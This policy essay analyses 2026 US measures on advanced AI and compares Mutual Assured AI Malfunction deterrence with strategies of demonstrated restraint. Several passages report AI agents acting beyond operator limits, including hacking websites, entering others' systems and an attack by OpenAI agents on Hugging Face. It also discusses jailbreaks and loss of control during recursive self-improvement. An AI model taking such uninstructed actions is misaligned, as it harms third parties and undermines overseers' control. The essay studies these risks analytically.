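Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to the post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its purpose is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of Americans. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

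Choosing an intelligence chief frames AI as a security matter, while including Ferguson brings in consumer protection. Hindustan Times lists Vice President Vance and Pete Hegseth among the other members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an external participant. Hegseth had already taken a firm position on speed in his January memorandum.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to Hindustan Times, which relies on other reports, the charter asks for recommendations on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, and for an account of the possible drawbacks of excessive regulation. It also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The Force has 120 days to report. The deadline is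 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the adoption of the charter, which would make it 12 February.

At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a risk study from the President's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest the administration's plans come to addressing loss of control. The White House's 2025 Action Plan treated poor understanding of AI mainly as an obstacle to using it in defence. The White House now wants advice on control as a risk to the public, although the study does not commit anyone to act on its findings.

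Incident reporting has advanced further. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). In the week of the first meeting, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. CNA reported that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

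The most concrete guidance came on 16 October, when NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a company's system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The agencies thus put the AI system in the role that security framings usually give to a hostile state or a criminal. Notifying the government is one of the ten practices, so it is also voluntary.

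The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases, with the stated aim of preventing misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law. It will also write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance measures. The guidance could give the Accord some indirect legal weight, because American prosecutors often consider a company's internal controls when deciding whether to charge it.

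### What the measures limit

The measures touch different stages in the life of a model, and only two of them concern training at all.

| Measure | What it touches | What it asks of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Release and early access; prosecution of people who misuse AI | Nothing, though developers may consult the government about unfinished models |
| Suspension for foreign nationals, June | Access | Nothing |
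| White House Accord, 29 September | Training and deployment | Monitoring by the developer |
| Super Intelligence Force, since 4 October | Reporting; possible future rules | Nothing so far |
| Key practices, 16 October | Training, testing and reporting | A risk assessment by the developer before starting |
| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Liability and misuse | Nothing |

No measure stops a training run, caps its compute or bars models from reaching a particular capability. The key practices come closest, since they advise developers to start or resume a run only when their leadership is satisfied with the assessed risk. The company that wants the run therefore decides whether it has met this condition. When developers paused training in 2026, they did so voluntarily.

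The lack of a limit is deliberate. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, Trump has rejected pleas for more regulation because he thinks it would hinder the United States in competing with China, and the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. In an interview that Townhall quotes, Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind increases the dangers from adversaries, while being first puts the country in a better position to deal with them.

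Clayton's argument is strongest where the danger is an adversary's AI. A country with the best models can find the flaws in its own software first, and the June order is an attempt to use that advantage. The incidents support his argument less, since the agents came from leading American companies. He could answer that the leading country learns about such failures early, and the agencies did produce guidance within months. But the companies' late disclosures give little reason to think the government could count on hearing about failures early.

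### Whether anyone can enforce the commitments

Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by authorisation from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would bring concrete protections or only good publicity. The legal position supports them, since the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* adds that the Accord seems to carry no legal force and that the material released with Trump's announcement of the Force gave it no role in enforcing the pledge. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding". A company that broke the pledge by hiring no auditor would embarrass itself, but it would not be breaking the law by doing so.

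Clayton replied that the government will still hold companies to account. In a 17 October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and told developers whose products hack a website that "you are responsible". He used the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The signatories themselves wrote in the Accord that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves.

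This is a better reply than the phrase "morally binding" suggests. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a public promise about safety controls might give it something to enforce. Anyone whose systems an agent damages may be able to sue. Congress may add pressure, since Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies. But most of these powers apply after something has gone wrong. The prospect of paying damages can make a developer more careful about an ordinary break-in, but it offers much less protection against a failure too large for any company to pay for, which is what concerns people who want to limit training.

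Liability can also discourage reporting. A developer that admits its agent entered someone else's system gives prosecutors or plaintiffs evidence they might otherwise never have found. The Force wants banks and power companies to be able to report attacks without legal risk, but Clayton has told AI developers that they will answer for the harm. If he also wants them to report promptly, he will probably have to offer them some protection or make reporting compulsory. Even if reporting were compulsory, someone outside the company would have to be able to notice a missing report, as independent researchers did in some of the 2026 cases.

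## Superintelligence Strategy: deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would be in danger, because its rivals would sabotage its project. It called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, at the time. The American strategy documents, the first of which appeared after the paper, treat a lead in AI as a source of security.

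Superintelligence Strategy starts from the idea of an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human researchers. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. According to the paper, a developer that started a recursion at full speed with present safeguards would probably lose control of it. A developer that kept control might gain a "strategic monopoly", an advantage large enough to cancel other states' nuclear deterrents, for example by locating their submarines or intercepting their missiles.

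A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it fails or succeeds. Few security framings combine these two fears, and the combination is politically useful. A Chinese general who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still support stopping an American attempt at recursive self-improvement, because he fears that the Americans would keep control of the resulting AI.

### Three parts with different effects on training

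Superintelligence Strategy combines MAIM with nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, and competitiveness, which strengthens a country's economy and armed forces.

| Part | Threat | Main methods | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (MAIM) | A rival's bid for dominance; loss of control during a recursion | Espionage, sabotage and the threat of both | Restrains the major powers' most dangerous projects |
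| Nonproliferation | Terrorists and pariah states | Tracking chips, guarding weights, blocking misuse | Denies these groups the chips and weights they would need |
| Competitiveness | Economic and military weakness; dependence on Taiwan for chips | Domestic chip and drone manufacturing, immigration of AI scientists | Supports more of it |

The nonproliferation measures borrow from nuclear controls. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and buyers would report every resale. A chip could also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from how long signals take to reach it from known landmarks, and shut itself down if it had crossed a border without permission. Superintelligence Strategy also proposes withholding the weights of any model that could help an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction.

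These measures leave the major powers free to train very capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their conclusion that the measures "do not halt but stabilize progress", and they hope superintelligence will eventually arrive through a slow recursion under international supervision.

### Why they reject a voluntary moratorium

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other strategies, including leaving developers, chips and models unrestricted, which it argues would arm terrorists. Another is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission of the US Congress recommended in 2024. The paper objects that satellites would easily spot the project's desert compound and that China would respond before it succeeded.

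The third was a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers halt development immediately or once tests find a hazardous capability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that armed forces want those capabilities, so a positive test would give them a reason to continue. They add that nobody can yet verify a halt, so each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They expect that, without a threat of force, some states would break any treaty and attempt a recursion.

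The point about armed forces is convincing for hacking but much less so for loss of control. No general wants a system that ignores orders, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself says that a full-speed recursion would probably produce one. If leaders believed this, their choice would look more like a Stag Hunt, where both sides most want mutual restraint, than a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

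The lack of verification is also a problem for MAIM, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. But MAIM can work with weaker evidence, because a saboteur only has to convince itself, while a treaty needs proof that both parties will accept. A moratorium can also include the use of force. In a 2023 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international halt whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes that article as its starting point.

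### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions against a rival's project as an escalation ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read the developer's internal messages and break into its staff's phones to learn what it is training.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with data or weights, or hackers quietly degrade a training run and make chips fail more often.
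3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power, knowing that the victim will notice.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The White House's 2025 Action Plan already asked for something like the lowest rung. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that it isn't advocating attacks, just as analysts of nuclear deterrence weren't advocating nuclear war. But it advises states to expand their stock of cyberattacks on AI projects, and one of its proposed measures of progress is the number of critical undisclosed software flaws that could disable a major project.

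To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" says each side must understand the escalation ladder in advance, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should also keep large stocks of chips away from reckless regimes and put big data centres far from cities. They need enough transparency to tell a data centre that runs chatbots from one where AI is developing better AI on its own. The paper suggests that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the developer was complying.

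A counterintuitive condition of this strategy is that neither side should fortify its data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. For AI, this would mean leaving some of a country's most valuable computers open to attack. American policy conflicts with this condition because it treats the theft of models as a threat, and the measures that keep thieves out of a network also keep out saboteurs.

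### The argument as premises

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) reduced the case for MAIM to three premises. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, but noted that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence.
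2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

These premises depend on practical requirements that apply to any threat of sabotage. China must be able to find the project and disable it without facing consequences it cannot tolerate.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent and the other two about 60 percent each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives roughly 25 percent, though the inputs are one researcher's judgements. He counts the second premise as true if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the 25 percent is his estimate of the chance of a delay at least that long. The chance that sabotage prevents an American superintelligence altogether must be lower.

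He also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Someone could accept the prediction and still think it is terrible news. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both the prediction and the recommendation.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who had worked closely on the original paper, answered the early critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It is now the fullest defence of MAIM.

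### Whether a rival would see a mortal threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence would bring world domination. They thought China was then only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a model if it wanted to. A state that stays that close has less to fear from its rival. Its nuclear forces would also be hard to disable, as Fearon argued.

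Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. They add that most frontier companies plan to automate their research, and that a government cannot base its security on the hope that all of them are wrong. This is a good but limited answer. MAIM depends on Chinese leaders fearing that superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent, whether or not it actually would.

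But states must fear a rival's project enough to attack a nuclear-armed country. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If that scepticism lasts, China may not think that stopping an American recursion is worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese security analysts to be as alert as American ones, but analysts do not decide whether to attack.

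### Finding the project in time

Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and said that spies or saboteurs could reach it during construction. This seems right for the largest clusters, but Wildeford and Delaney worry about later methods that spread training across many smaller sites. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM accepted that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence and that states will eventually have to deal with the problem.

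A satellite also shows only that a data centre exists. A foreign agency has to break into the developer's systems to learn whether a recursion is under way, and what it finds there may be unclear. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *Refining MAIM* in a personal capacity, points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Its abilities can also grow after training if it is connected to better tools. The incidents of 2026 support him, since a spy who read a company's messages might have learned nothing about agent behaviour that the company itself had apparently not noticed.

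Deterrence also depends on how fast a recursion would move. Abecassis warns that one might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Nobody has observed a recursion, so neither side can be confident. Even on the slower estimate, the rival would have only part of that period to carry out a successful attack, because its agencies would first have to notice the change, confirm it and persuade their leaders.

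Delaney also argues that MAIM can work only if AI progresses at a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, China will miss it, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a lead large enough to alarm its rivals.

### Where the red line lies

A red line is an action that will trigger a response. In nuclear deterrence it is usually a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. AI development has no equally clear line, and critics expect states to advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war, which strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis argues that AI's contribution to AI research will rise smoothly, so there may be no particular day when recursive self-improvement begins. He also thinks that drawing the line at fully automated research would be dangerously late, because a state could come very close to a decisive advantage without crossing it.

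Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a large fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI without human involvement, but they say deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If a state crosses an unclear line, rivals can use mild sabotage to warn it that it has done so.

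Hendrycks and colleagues are right that vague threats can deter, but a state can avoid attacking another country's power grid more easily than it can avoid crossing a line on AI research. Its normal business never brings it close to attacking a grid, whereas AI developers automate a little more of their research every month, and their business depends on it. A vague line will make a cautious government stop early and leave a bold one free to keep testing its rival. Early sabotage may correct the bold government, but only if that government recognises the damage as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that training runs fail unpredictably even without interference, which gives attackers cover but makes sabotage a poor warning.

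Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Spies can see both, though such an early line would delay some benefits of AI. He later co-wrote, with Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty to halt dangerous advances.

### Disabling the project

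If China found the project and decided that it had gone too far, it could attack, but Abecassis doubts that this would do more than slow the project down. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample.

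Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because the threat makes developers spend money on protection instead of research and can push them towards less risky methods. A delay may also matter more than Abecassis allows. If the American lead is six months and sabotage delays the leader by six months, China catches up and the US loses its chance to be the only country with superintelligence. But a short lead also gives China less reason to attack, unless it expects a recursion to widen the gap.

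Attacks may become harder as AI improves cyber defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours MAIM, which it expects to slow both sides down. But it warns that if projects came to resist hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack alone and become dangerously unstable. A government might then have to choose between launching a missile strike and doing nothing.

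### Retaliation by the victim

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction and find MAIM worse in most respects. An attack on an AI project may fail, and the victim can threaten to retaliate. The United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war by attacking a data centre.

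Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because it works by stopping a project before completion. A saboteur therefore does not need a guaranteed second strike, since it intends to act first. But this does not answer the worry that fear of the victim's retaliation will prevent the sabotage. The commenter who defended MAIM took this worry more seriously, describing a threat of all-out retaliation as "effective hardening" and considering it a plausible, though destabilising, way for a state to escape MAIM.

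Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to an answer when they predict that states will start to see a bid for superintelligence as something like an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Most governments would probably agree at present, because bombing a data centre would be an attack on a normal commercial activity.

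Norms can change quickly in a crisis. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

The RAND commentators also fear that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM merely brings some order to it. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a government that has spent years preparing attacks on its rival's data centres and announcing its willingness to carry them out can act on a false report more quickly.

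Two of the RAND critics have since offered alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient without restricting the pace of progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and assurance.

### When the threat deters a developer

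One might expect the danger of losing control to deter developers by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why it may not. Its model of a nuclear standoff asks how large the gain from victory, *V*, must be before a first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the attempt. The strike pays only if

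*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With π = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the gain must exceed 120. If the damage doubles to 200, the gain must exceed 220, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's model of the race to AGI, the size of *D* does not affect a state's choice. Waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because the rival may cause one anyway, and each side suffers from it whether or not it raced.

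MAIM can be understood as an attempt to supply the missing penalty, because sabotage falls on the state that races. How well this works depends on the developer's calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 and that the project costs 20. Let *s* be the probability that sabotage stops the project in time. The expected value of going ahead is

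100(1 − *s*) − 20.

If giving up the project is worth 0, the threat deters only when *s* is greater than 80 percent. Other assumptions change the threshold considerably.

| The developer's situation | Sabotage deters if it succeeds with a probability above |
|---|---|
| It has spent nothing, and giving up is worth 0 | 80% |
| It has already spent 18 of the 20 | 98% |
| Successful sabotage comes with further punishment worth −60 | 50% |
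| Giving up leads to shared development worth 30 | 50% |
| Giving up lets the rival win, worth −50 | No probability is high enough |

Sabotage has to come in time, so late detection weakens deterrence. If a timely attack works 95 percent of the time, the rival needs about an 84 percent chance of detecting the project soon enough for *s* to reach 80 percent. If that chance is only 60 percent, *s* falls to 57 percent, the project has an expected value of 23, and the developer goes ahead.

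If a rival discovers the project late, its threat comes after the developer has spent most of the money. The developer can then save only 2 by stopping, and the threshold rises to 98 percent. Since even a timely attack works only 95 percent of the time, the threat can no longer deter the developer. Rehman and colleagues made essentially this objection, arguing that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by losing it to an attack.

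Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still raises the cost of continuing. In the example, if the developer must spend another 20 on protection before it starts, the threshold falls from 80 to 60 percent. But the protection may also make sabotage less likely to succeed. Risk aversion helps MAIM more clearly because, as Abecassis notes, a leader may refuse a gamble with a high chance of losing a huge investment even if its expected value is positive.

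The last two rows of the table are probably the most important for policy. A government that expects to share in slow, joint development can be deterred by a much weaker threat than one that expects its rival to race on alone. Deterring the second government requires punishment beyond the project itself, which means threatening action at the top of the escalation ladder. If both governments face credible sabotage with a probability above their thresholds, neither gains by racing alone, so MAIM can settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own choice. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* is therefore too sweeping in claiming that it never does, although real governments may not meet this condition.

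### An unwritten cap

If MAIM works, fear of sabotage limits training without a written cap. The developer has to guess how much a foreign government will tolerate, and that tolerance could change with a new leader, a crisis over Taiwan or a mistaken intelligence report.

The threat of sabotage is also hard to confine to dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary AI services and most development to continue, with sabotage reserved for destabilising projects, such as those in which AI carries out AI research autonomously. But as Abecassis points out, a new model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if its developer only wanted to sell a programming tool. A rival that takes the danger seriously may therefore come to object to frontier training in general.

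Agreed red lines and better visibility would reduce the guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to monitor a red line, and has to monitor it before it can credibly threaten anyone for crossing it. Deterrence might avoid this problem if, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, it can begin with what each state can do alone and mature into international verification. That could work for something as visible as a very large data centre, but it is less plausible for the research inside, where espionage is least reliable and inspections would be most useful.

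The standoff is supposed to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues want any eventual recursion to go slowly and with a very low tolerance for risk. As a standard, they cite the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the long run, then, they want something close to pacing, enforced by threats of sabotage. Delaney thinks verification will decide whether such an arrangement can last for years, because without it each side would be tempted to break out in secret first.

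MAIM also assumes that governments decide what to train, but in the United States private companies decide, and they don't have to report their training runs. The US government could not honestly assure China that no American company had started a recursion, and it might first learn of one from a Chinese complaint or an act of sabotage. To keep to any red line, it would first have to monitor its own developers.

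## Showing restraint so that rivals do not attack first

A government whose AI projects might provoke an attack can try to remove its rival's reason for attacking. The argument for this starts from the theory of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be much weaker later.

### Why a weakening state may choose war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. One obstacle is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and they can gain by bluffing. Another is that no authority can make a state keep its word. A rising state would promise moderation to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but its rival knows that it can demand more once it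 is strong.

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon thinks it would have been pointless for Russia to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. The promise would have been obviously unenforceable, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted into a more aggressive policy whatever it had originally intended. In his model, the weakening state fights because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion.

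Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced the danger to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose war destroys a share *d* of what the states are fighting over, and the rising state's probability of winning will soon increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the weakening state attacks when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 20 percent, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, which seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers. But the formula assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. If superior AI let one side win with almost no losses, the other would have nothing to bargain with, and even a ruinous war today could look better to it than waiting. Thirty years after his 1995 theory, Fearon doubted that AI could give anyone such an advantage. But *Will competition over advanced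 AI lead to war?* applies the theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

### The rival's calculation

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adapt this theory to a United States that might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field and to keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible. But a rival could still fear that the United States would use one to threaten its survival as a country, which they call trampling. In their model, the rival waits only if

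*pV* ≤ *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the United States turns out to be aggressive once it has the advantage, *V* is the rival's loss if the United States tramples it, and *c* is the cost of a preventive war.

A real rival would also be unsure whether the United States will ever have the advantage. The table adds this doubt, using invented numbers. The rival loses 100 if it is trampled and 20 if it starts a preventive war, so it attacks if its expected loss from waiting exceeds 20.

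| Situation | Chance of a decisive American advantage | Chance of trampling if so | Expected loss from waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 40% | 60% | 24 | Attack |
| Partly credible promise | 40% | 40% | 16 | Wait |
| Same promise, advantage certain | 100% | 40% | 40 | Attack |
| Very credible promise, advantage certain | 100% | 15% | 15 | Wait |

A promise that the rival only partly believes can therefore prevent a war, provided the rival is also unsure of American capability. Much of Patell and Guest's argument depends on this. They add that if a rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

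Restraint seems less likely to prevent an attack if the rival has an option less damaging to itself than war. If the rival would lose only 5 from covert sabotage that worked just as well, an expected loss of 16 would still give it good reason to act. Reassurance is therefore more likely to prevent a missile strike than a cyberattack.

The promise also covers only the rival's survival. A United States that kept it could still use its strength to win disputes over Taiwan or trade, which is the unfavourable peace in Fearon's theory. Suppose the rival expects to lose 30 in these disputes whenever the United States has the advantage but does not trample it. The rival's expected loss under the partly credible promise then rises from 16 to 23.2, so it attacks after all. A convincing policy of restraint would probably also have to address those disputes.

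### A limit on use, with no limit on training

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten the existence of America's adversaries, even if the United States acquires AI that would by default let it easily overpower them. They do not cover preserving an international balance of AI capabilities or not building superintelligence, which are two other ways to lower the risk of war. The United States could therefore adopt their strategy and keep training ever more capable models.

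*AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad. It favours looser regulation at home so that American AI companies can grow, which is nearly the opposite of restraint in training AI.

Private companies are building these systems, but Patell and Guest argue that the government already buys AI from them for military use and may become more closely involved. Rivals may also see little difference between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, with the power of the American state.

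### Making the promise believable

An aggressive government would make the same promise as a restrained one, so the promise must come with an expense or a penalty that tells the two apart or changes what the aggressive one does. Only a penalty for breaking the promise can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive American government would gain 200 from trampling its rival and that a preventive war would cost the United States 50. The aggressive government would gladly spend 30 in advance on a show of restraint, avoid the war and collect the 200 later. The show would deter it only by costing more than 250, and a restrained government would rather fight the war than spend that much. A penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 200 to cancel the gain.

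Penalties of that size are hard to find. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and other states might have no means of punishing a country that dominated them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive leader, or power may tempt the present one.

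They think no single near-term measure overcomes these problems, but several together might reassure a rival enough not to attack first. The last three measures in the table are more speculative.

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Patell and Guest's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Sustained talks show consistent aims | Cheap talk alone; supports costlier measures |
| Sovereignty in model specifications (developers' statements of how a model should behave) | Models refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty | A useful signal; no guarantee, since models do not reliably obey |
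| Limits built into chips | Models lack the most threatening abilities | Possibly several years away; models could still help invent weapons |
| Appointments | Officials have a record of restraint | Weak alone |
| Rules on government use | Audits and public procedures make misuse harder | A minor but real cost |
| Oversight of secret weapons programmes | Congress learns more about AI-derived weapons | May also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are coming |
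| Congressional control of first strikes | A president who strikes alone pays a political price | Stronger if Congress gets more authority, but harder to pass |
| Escrow | The United States forfeits assets if it breaks its word | Among the more promising costs; hard to make large enough |
| Active shields | Weapons work only after an enemy attacks | Could guarantee restraint, if rivals can verify them and nobody can fool them |
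| Automatic degradation | An American first strike disables key American assets | A false alarm could be disastrous |

A government could easily evade some of these measures. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert action, so Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline.

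The escrow proposal would house American AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time.

Some active shields could be fairly simple. A missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace only has to detect its location, whereas one that fires only in response to aggression has to determine whether an attack has occurred. Automatic degradation resembles the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

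Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it difficult to make a credible promise of restraint if rivals were confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample them. Even then, such a promise might be feasible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They expect restraint to work better in the more realistic case where rivals are uncertain, and they claim only that it deserves comparison with other strategies.

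This conclusion is reasonable, but it creates a timing problem. The measures available soon are weak and depend on the rival's doubts about American capability. Those doubts will shrink if AI keeps improving, so a promise of restraint will be most persuasive when the danger of attack is lowest. The stronger measures would have to be ready before those doubts fade, yet Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today.

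### A mutual promise, and resilience if it fails

Mazarr proposes that the potential attacker make a promise too. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's progress in AI, the opposite of the threat behind MAIM. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", therefore adds better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which includes stronger cybersecurity and data centres that are harder to destroy.

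The proposal depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone total dominance. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If the forecast is right, Powell's condition for war will be hard to meet, because no single shift in power will be large and fast enough.

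He thinks the more immediate danger is a series of separate incidents in which people misuse AI or models cause harm on their own. In February 2026 he thought the first might come within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. A pledge between governments would not have prevented that attack, but better cyber defence might have.

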